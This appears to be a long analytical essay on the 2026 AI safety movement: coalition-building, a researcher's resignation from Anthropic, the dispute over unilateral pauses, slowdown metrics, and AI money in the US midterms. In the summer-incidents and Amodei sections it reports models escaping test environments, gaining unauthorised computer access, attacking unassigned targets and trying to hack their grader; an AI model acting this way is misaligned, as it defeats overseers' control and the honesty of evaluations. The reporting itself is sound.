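Organisers answer that the alternative has already failed. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never outweigh the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, and needs powerful allies, which in practice means workers, customers, investors and voters. McCoy would begin with the people AI is already hurting, because he thinks they will fight hardest. Such a coalition would campaign about jobs, children and surveillance, and blame the same unaccountable companies for these problems and for the extinction risk. The trials in which extinction came last among the messages tested support that choice of subjects.

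Social Change Lab, which ran one of those trials, lists what movements need in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. In 2025 it thought that people had grievances about AI but that nobody had connected them. Its researcher Cathy Rogers argues that the climate movement thrives on a mixture of tactics, from shareholder votes to roadblocks, because everyone in it agrees on the goal of limiting warming. Her example of a useful radical flank is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked motorways in 2021. The public disliked them, but Rogers credits them with making home insulation a national issue, on which moderate groups then won policy changes. Soaring gas prices also gave ministers a reason to act, so the protesters deserve only part of the credit.

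Rogers herself doubts whether the people worried about AI could agree on a single goal, and this is the weakest point in her argument. A screenwriter who wants control over scripts and a researcher who fears superintelligence don't need the same law. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly and combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support. But 20 years passed between the founding of its main committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, longer than most people in PauseAI think they have.

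Leicht is right about technical rules, which an expert body can revise much more easily than a crowd can. But a movement doesn't have to write them. Its supporters could have defended Biden's executive order without knowing what a computing threshold was. The two sides are also closer than their titles suggest, since Leicht's groups of workers, artists and young people are the constituencies McCoy wants to ally with. They disagree about whether AI safety donors should help unite those groups, and whether anyone in the alliance should talk about extinction.

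The first attempts at such an alliance bear out part of Leicht's warning. On 20 October 2026 Irreplaceable organised a national walkout to "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners. Two came from the AI safety side: Stop the AI Race, and Evitable, which David Krueger founded to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI. Most of the others were progressive organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United. The demand was still close to a pause, and the page quoted someone who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent.

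The political drift was clearer. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US had told Transformer a year earlier that the cause must avoid "at all costs" the partisan split that overtook climate change, but few Republicans would feel comfortable with those partners. In London on 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull the Plug led hundreds of people towards Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They wanted AI regulation and, as climate activists, a halt to data centre expansion.

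## The September 2026 Anthropic resignation and the dispute over stopping

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". His warning was much the same as that of protesters outside AI companies' offices, who have rarely numbered more than a few hundred, but it reached a far larger audience overnight. Accelerationists and other sceptics attacked the warning. AI safety advocates mostly agreed with it but disagreed about whether people who believe it should go on working for the companies.

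### The summer before

In July, two months before the resignation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers. OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face, was more serious. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring.

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that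 competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

The 1,171 signatories used their position cautiously, since they did not threaten to leave. Belfield had thought AI specialists were powerful because companies could not easily replace them, and OpenAI's staff had helped restore Sam Altman in 2023 by making that threat.

### The thread and the replies

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He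 thought private companies should not make that decision alone, and suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he feared the technology could kill people on a vast scale.

The Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, not people, so the number of readers was probably much lower. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's account of the affair, reported that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar complaint about safety, had received only 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

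Paddo credits the replies for the difference. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to one. Two days later, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views and the Coxon post it quoted had 24.1 million, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected such replies. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Pachocki said the time called for "extreme caution". Drake Thomas of Anthropic offered to give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival.

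The replies explain much of the attention the resignation received, since earlier resignations had mostly met silence from colleagues. The summer's incidents had also made the public more receptive, and the launch was well prepared. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes. Paddo reads this as an ordinary press embargo.

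Critics questioned Coxon's credentials. He had joined Anthropic only in July, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised that he could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". The objection is fair for Anthropic's internal affairs but weaker for the industry, where Coxon had worked for three years. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the atmosphere inside the labs. People who work together do tend to adopt one another's fears, but Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, told the BBC the same week that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

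Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already been drafting a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, said he would soon introduce it. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to block state AI laws, called the thread "scary as hell".

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They were alarmed for the same reasons. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, in which agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the computers on the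 internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how models are trained. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of others.
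2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, rather than halt, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He had not wanted the pause proposed in 2023 because, he argued, the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. He compared studying them for signs of future danger to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for research on the models themselves, but it doesn't apply to tools for verifying a slowdown. People could have started building those in 2023,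 and Amodei's own employees said in July 2026 that such tools did not yet exist.

The only step Anthropic could take alone does not slow AI development. Evaluators who report on a company make its promises easier to check, but they cannot stop a training run. In 2024 Anthropic was among those asking for a weaker SB 1047, the bill that would have required yearly audits. Any slowdown would come from the second step, which depends on rivals and on a government that opposed strong regulation.

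Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, also counted people at Google DeepMind among Amodei's supporters. Nvidia and Meta refused to back the plan, and within days the Associated Press reported divisions in the tech industry over a coordinated slowdown. Commercial interest could account for both refusals, because Nvidia sells the chips used for training and Meta trails the leading labs. But Musk's company trails them too, yet he responded favourably, and he had also supported SB 1047. President Trump responded to Amodei by praising the AI race.

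Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. He objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by the company that was winning. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei can answer that he had asked governments to impose the first step on everyone. Until they do, Anthropic decides for itself what pace is too fast, which was Coxon's complaint.

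### The backlash and who organised it

Model Republic, the Midas Project's publication, studied the hostile reaction on social media. It examined more than 10,000 posts and put Innovation Council Action, an accelerationist advocacy group, at the centre of the backlash. This was a much larger body of evidence than in its earlier work tracing copied posts against a bill on chip exports, which involved about a dozen accounts.

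Posts can show who wrote what, when, and in whose words, but not why a person posted, whether they would have done so unprompted, or whether any reader changed their mind. An organisation at the centre of a network does not necessarily direct it, and may only be the most prominent voice among people who already agree. Model Republic itself noted that AI safety groups are also well funded and that some critics had no ties to the industry. One critic, Karpf, wants companies to have less power.

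Sceptics applied the same test to Coxon, pointing to the embargo and to fellowships that safety donors pay for. If a coordinated launch discredits a message, it discredits both sides, so it is more useful to ask whether people hide their employers or backers. Hubinger and the others posted under their own names as employees of the companies they were criticising, so readers could judge their interests.

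A separate accusation was that the warnings were a trick by the companies to serve those interests. Scott Alexander, who writes one of the blogs most widely read in the AI safety community, lists three versions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026): that the warnings are meant to distract from present harms, to bring about regulatory capture, or to make the product sound powerful. He answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Katja Grace and colleagues. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or more.

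This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that they don't serve the companies' interests, since a sincere belief can also be profitable. Anthropic's shares sold at a record valuation two months after its alignment lead predicted possible extinction, so the warnings did the company no obvious commercial harm.

### Two plans for people who expect the worst

Later in October Alexander published "Against SURA", which started the largest argument inside AI safety since the resignation. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters think that staff who believe their company is recklessly building something that might end the world should leave at once and tell the press and governments why. They would also like a whole company to shut down and explain why. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues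 that if a firm worth hundreds of billions closed because it did not know how to make its product safe, politicians would have to take the danger seriously.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. He objects to people who campaign mainly or only for SURA, and wants to keep open what he calls Plan C. Under Plan C, the more responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can to get as far ahead of the others as possible, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

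Plan C is close to the argument on which Anthropic was founded, and to the one Coxon gave up when he left. Its logic depends on a comparison of risks. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a careful company leads, 20 percent if a careless one does, and 5 percent if everyone pauses. These numbers are invented to show the structure of the choice. If a careful company stops for good, and its example has a probability *s* of bringing about a general pause, the risk is

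5*s* + 20(1 − *s*) percent

That is lower than 15 percent only if *s* is above one third. Someone who thinks a shutdown would make governments act will prefer SURA, and someone who doesn't will prefer Plan C.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone, and that a company could instead make its pause conditional. It would halt its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products instead of dismissing them, invite others to follow, and resume if they did not. If the attempt failed, the company would lose only part of its lead. If the risk after a failed pause were 16 percent instead of 20, the pause would be worth trying with only a 1 in 11 chance of success. A company can also define its own pause around its existing teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals.

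Irving rejects the idea that companies will find conditional agreements simpler. A promise to stop if others stop requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do. This is a problem for the protesters who marched from Anthropic's office in March, because they wanted such a promise.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, puts the burden of proof on whoever keeps building. He thinks it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, whatever the calculation shows. He also argues that every advance by a careful company uses up some of the time left. If so, the 15 and 20 percent in the example are not fixed, because a leader that races hard makes its rivals race harder. This is the best practical objection to Plan C, and the history of DeepMind, OpenAI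 and Anthropic lends it support.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, compares Plan C with the openly nationalist wish for America to dominate AI. He writes that the two differ greatly in tone but amount to the same thing in practice, because in both a group that considers itself good races to build dangerous AI before anyone worse can. This objection fits the fear of concentrated power behind his defensive version of accelerationism. It holds even if the careful company is more careful, since people elsewhere have no way to check and no vote. Buterin, who had called Alexander one of his heroes since his teens, also thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from seeking broad coalitions to relying on small ones.

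Alexander replied that he also favours bargains that benefit everyone, and had said repeatedly that a mutual pause was his first choice. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on one. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes the exchange and finds Alexander's position distasteful, but says the strongest argument should win rather than the loudest.

Coxon's case gives some support to both sides. Neither company stopped, but the resignation got the warning more attention than any petition had, so Mowshowitz is right that quitting can raise awareness. The people who stayed and confirmed the thread had mostly kept quiet until Coxon quit. But the thread carried weight partly because they confirmed it, and nobody in the industry could have done so if every worried researcher had already resigned.

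### Who gets a say

Both plans leave the decision with a few thousand employees. Katja Grace, who led the survey that Alexander cites, has argued for involving the public instead. The revocation of President Biden's order on AI is one reason to agree. Amodei also writes that society must have a say and needs time to deliberate. Plan C is hard to reconcile with that, because a company that depends on a secret lead cannot easily consult anyone about how to use it.

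The difficulty is reaching people. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) launched a campaign around the idea that the public never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, with a film meant for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the film never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone, and that viewers might confuse the term with Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI. Another user thought the film was good enough because plenty of people already distrust AI companies. The message trials in which extinction ranked last support rcc's view. However, consent may be a better theme than extinction because it presents a remote danger as something a company is doing to the viewer now.

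### Limits on level or on speed

The leading companies then began to discuss how a slowdown might work. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Brockman was also facing pressure from his staff over his political donations.

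Amodei had proposed to restrain the rate of progress, whereas Altman and Brockman wanted checkpoints along the way. Either approach needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the *i*-th word of a passage of *N* words the probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one tenth scores 10, and one that always gives it one fifth scores 5, so lower scores are better. The measure is attractive because anyone with access to a model can compute its score on the same texts.

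Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for completing tasks. That training can make a model far better at writing or hacking software without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could fail to limit the most worrying abilities.

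Kaplan's criticism is convincing, though a company that leads on other measures has reason to make it. Publishing the figures was still a modest gain, since rivals rarely disclose such numbers. In early December, Alexander's second choice, a pause among the careful companies, had not got past discussion of what measure to use. The companies had not agreed on a limit and had no outside body to enforce one.

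### A frame dispute with factions, not a schism

The SURA quarrel is a frame dispute. Alexander, Mowshowitz and Irving agree that AI might kill everyone and that racing makes this more likely, and Alexander and Mowshowitz both support a global pause. They disagree about what to do if nobody else will pause. They also appeal to different motives from Benford's list. SURA's supporters appeal to duty, arguing that a person should not help build such AI whatever others do, while the case for Plan C rests on efficacy, the hope that staying will improve the odds. Buterin's disagreement is more fundamental, because he sees the small group in charge as part of the problem.

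Two factions have begun to form around these answers, but they still argue on the same forums and reply to one another by name. Coxon left Anthropic but remained in the AI safety community, and he founded no rival to either, so his departure was not a schism. Anthropic's founding by people who had left OpenAI was much closer to a schism.

The community has no formal membership, so a schism would show in its institutions, not in harsh blog posts, even many of them. The clearest sign would be a training programme such as MATS refusing to send people to AI companies, or losing its mentors to a new programme that refused. Funding could also divide if groups that want a halt turned down money from Anthropic's staff and set up a separate fund. Another sign would be safety organisations lobbying against each other in Congress, some for Sanders's pause and others for a bill that lets companies continue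 under audit.

Balser's study suggests paying more attention to outside conditions than to how heated the argument is. Once Anthropic's employees are free to donate most of their shares, groups that now disagree about the company in principle will have to decide whether to accept the money, much as PauseAI's leaders had to decide about breaking the law.

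## AI money and data centre votes in the 2026 US elections

The AI industry's staff and investors took their disagreements into the November 2026 midterm elections, which decided every House seat and about a third of the Senate. Accelerationists organised first, in August 2025, when the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with a promised $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that it would share David Sacks's approach to regulation and support candidates of both parties.

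Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent heavily against a few critics of the industry, which gave other politicians a reason not to criticise it. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, described Leading the Future as an attempt to do the same for AI.

### Four networks

Groups with their own funding soon opposed Leading the Future. One was Public First, the AI safety community's network. Two others, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, belong to the AI Populists, who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

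| Network | Main donors | Message | Spending on candidates | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One light federal law should replace state rules | $28 million to $32 million, with just over $20 million left | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Frontier labs need binding rules, and both parties should support them | Roughly $39 million, including allies | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
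| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and two teachers' and professors' unions | Taking the AI industry's money should cost a politician votes | $1.2 million by mid-October | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Democrats are the party that stands up to the AI industry | $4 million announced | All six of its targets lost |

The figure for Public First is an estimate. It is what remains of the pro-regulation total after subtracting the two populist groups' spending.

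Published totals differ because they include different things and were taken on different dates. The tracker that Gage relies on adds up independent expenditures, the spending for or against candidates that committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). In April the tracker's publisher, Transformer (2026), put the total at $11.71 million, of which accelerationists had spent $8.15 million. By late June the total had passed $50 million, and the pro-regulation side had spent nearly $28 million to the accelerationists' $22 million. On 6 November the total was $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from accelerationists and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups.

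*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that another tracker, run by the writer Molly White, put the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Much of the gap seems to be on the accelerationist side. Stan cites a report that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Adding this to the $22 million that accelerationists had spent by late June gives about $32 million, not $27.9 million. Press reports also put the network's spending on one Senate candidate at $4.8 million, while the tracker recorded $3.2 million. Even at the higher figure, accelerationists spent about $12 million less than their opponents. Both totals predate the reports that committees had to file by 3 December, so the final sums may be slightly higher.

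Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger total, more than $180 million, for contributions from AI companies, executives and investors, including those to groups that don't disclose their donors. Some of that money was never spent, and some went to things other than independent expenditures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis in The Intercept, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

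None of these sums was large by the standards of the election. Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), more than six times as much as all the AI groups combined.

### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary to succeed the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler in the 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary would in effect choose its next member of Congress. An early advertisement, quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2026), warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation."

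Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Pro-safety committees spent more than twice as much supporting him, $19 million, of which about $15 million came from Public First. Against that combined total of about $27 million, The Intercept counted $21.3 million from the two main networks alone, which was two-fifths of everything they spent in the primaries.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote and had received little from either AI network. Lasher told the two AI companies in a victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and by October was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million on a race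 that another supporter of the RAISE Act won, and Public First had spent nearly twice that without getting its candidate elected.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigned for the California laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future stepped in, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made Bores famous, but $19 million of supportive advertising would have raised an obscure candidate's standing too. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The result is poor evidence that AI money on either side decides elections.

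Leading the Future's spending may have had an effect even if it didn't decide Bores's race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who saw $8 million of attacks on Bores might quietly drop a bill, and there is no way to count bills that are never introduced. But the signal weakened in November, when Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress. Public First had given $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting him.

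Kovacevich also thinks that Leading the Future would not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state laws. Calvin thinks the network's attacks strengthened its opponents. Both can be right, since Meyer and Staggenborg expect opposing movements to sustain each other.

### Why the money stopped coming

Leading the Future had more than $51 million on hand in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, after moving $20 million to its Democratic and Republican arms. It reported no new donations from July to September.

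The Brockmans gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, half of the $50 million it had announced from them. In February 2026 the super PAC said the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never came (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Press reports that Greg Brockman "pulled" a $25 million gift refer to this second donation, and the super PAC kept the first. The network's three largest sources therefore provided $75 million instead of $100 million.

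Brockman's employees had objected. At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, which he had helped found. On 1 June OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* noted that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", although the company says it neither funds nor directs the group. About ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more, which became public only at the end of September.

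Seven OpenAI employees then gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That sum was tiny compared with Brockman's, and their influence came from working for him, the kind of bargaining power that Belfield described. Brockman never said that the protests changed his mind, but he came close to saying so in his message to staff.

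Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, broke with the super PAC Fairshake in August 2024 over a lack of shared values, Fortune (2024) reported. He joined Leading the Future a year later, and in October 2026 an aide said that he wished he had never given it money. Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that both super PACs made the mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. When a network promises only to help an industry whose allies are mostly in one party, donors from the other party have little reason to stay.

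Hashim and Irwin put most of the blame on the network's position. After the summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, they argue, voters wanted regulation, and the network could no longer defend blocking state laws without offering a federal standard. Their publication depends on AI safety money and took some credit for the staff revolt, so it isn't a neutral judge. But Leading the Future behaved as though it agreed with them. In the autumn it spent mainly on uncompetitive races, and it spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Alliance for a Better Future, an allied group, spent $810,000 on Senator Susan Collins, who had helped to defeat the ban on state AI laws.

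### The campaign to make AI money toxic

The populist groups mostly attacked candidates instead of promoting them. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates in both parties whom Leading the Future supported, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The group's stated goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together attacked only Republicans. It was led by Karthik Ganapathy and by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

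QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, got more than 50 groups to back a pledge to refuse support from the super PAC Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan among the signatories. The pledge is partly symbolic, because candidates can't stop a super PAC from buying advertisements for them and can only disown the help. It still makes the help less valuable, since an opponent can ask why a candidate hasn't signed.

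These groups sometimes borrow the safety community's arguments. In a statement, Ryan complained about jobs, water and AI models that commit "felony-level cyberattacks", and Tom Perriello, a congressional candidate in Virginia, cited warnings of existential risk from people who build AI. But the populists mainly object to rich companies buying power, and that objection also applies to Anthropic's money. Voters of Tomorrow, a youth group in the coalition, condemned elections that become "proxy wars between AI companies". So far the campaign has mostly targeted Leading the Future rather than Public First. If politicians came to see all AI money as a political liability, the safety community would also lose its largest source of campaign funds.

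### Data centres on the ballot

On election day, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI. Almost 20 were in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Capital B, a nonprofit news organisation that covers Black communities, reported that opponents of data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city. Utilities usually recover the cost of new power plants and lines from all their customers, so residents fear paying for a technology company's electricity. Many centres evaporate water to cool their machines, which is a serious matter in dry regions, and some burn gas or diesel on site. They also take up a lot of land. In Utah, the proposed Stratos project, backed by the television personality Kevin O'Leary, became a focus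 of opposition because of its size and demand for water.

These campaigns seem to have been mostly local. Gage credits them to a "populist horseshoe" of left-wing populists and Trump's populist supporters opposed to the industry, rather than to the networks that paid for congressional advertising. They are a good example of what Walsh called a suddenly imposed grievance. When a company announces a project, people who have never thought much about AI have neighbours to organise with, an official to lobby and a date on which to vote. This helps explain why the opposition to data centres attracted voters that PauseAI never did.

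The voters share only some of the AI safety community's aims. A company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power, recycling its water or building somewhere else, without making its models any safer. A town's ban applies equally to a centre that trains frontier models and one that stores family photographs. If enough towns refused, AI companies might run short of computing power, which would please people who want a pause. But the companies could instead build in places that would accept them, including countries beyond the reach of American safety law. Both groups agree that a company should need someone else's permission to go ahead, and that may be enough for an alliance on some bills.

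The score of 40 to 1 also overstates national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are numerous and organised. Anger at data centres doesn't always decide races between candidates. In a June congressional primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make the Stratos project a central issue against Representative Blake Moore. Moore won after refusing to oppose the project outright and calling data centres important to national security.

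### What the winners can take credit for

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Any effect of AI on the results is hard to separate from the national swing, in which Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

The populists' perfect record was unremarkable for a group that attacked vulnerable Republicans. Gage counts 11 defeats out of 11 targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so there were only ten people, nine of them Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) compared outside spending with the results, using FEC filings up to 13 November. The main Democratic super PAC for House races put 91 percent of its money on the winning side, and its Senate counterpart put 100 percent.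 The figures for the equivalent Republican groups were 4 percent and 3 percent. If each of the nine Republicans had a 91 percent chance of losing, all nine would lose about 43 percent of the time (0.91⁹ ≈ 0.43), and more often in a wave, when races tend to move together.

The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost after Guardrails Alliance attacked him. His defeat is better evidence for the populists, because the swing to the Democrats can't explain it. But Gomez had nearly lost to another Democrat in 2022, so he may have been vulnerable anyway.

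A candidate's party predicted the results much better than AI money did. The Democrats Public First backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Florida's 25th district, where the usual sides were reversed, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

Accelerationists spent more backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than any other general-election candidate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname may have helped Andrews in a state that rarely elects Democrats, but Republican Senate candidates also lost in Maine, Michigan and Iowa.

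In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, a large share for a subject that barely featured in 2024. But voters can call many issues major factors, and the question combined AI with data centres. The figure also doesn't show which way the issue affected people's votes. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people to weigh 39 issues against one another. AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th. It may have climbed further after the Hugging Face attack and the September resignation, but it would have needed to rise a long way to overtake the leading issues.

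Opposing the AI industry did candidates no visible harm, even in some Republican races. Doug Fiefia won a June election for the Utah state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and attacking AI super PACs by name. That weakens Leading the Future's threat, which depends on politicians believing that supporting regulation will hurt them.

### Plans for 2028

Accelerationists can reasonably blame their November losses on a terrible year for Republicans, since most of their losing candidates were Republicans, and the candidates they backed in safe seats will be in Congress to hear their arguments. In July, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, spoke of building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". The crypto group Fairshake also had a bad year. Only 22 percent of the $72.5 million its Republican arm spent on the general election supported winners,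 and Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake had spent more than $10 million in Illinois against a Senate candidate who won the primary. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's method, which may work only when voters aren't paying attention to the industry.

Leading the Future softened its language after Bores lost. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said that it would back candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", a phrase that many AI safety advocates could have used. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Leading the Future told reporters that "2028 will show who actually cares" and that it had always planned for several election cycles.

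Hashim and Irwin expect the network to return with a much more partisan plan. That would please its remaining large donors, but it would lose the network the Democratic allies it needs while Democrats control Congress. It would also make the network more dependent on Andreessen and Horowitz, now that Conway and the Brockmans have stopped giving. Its opponents may have far more to spend by then, once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares.
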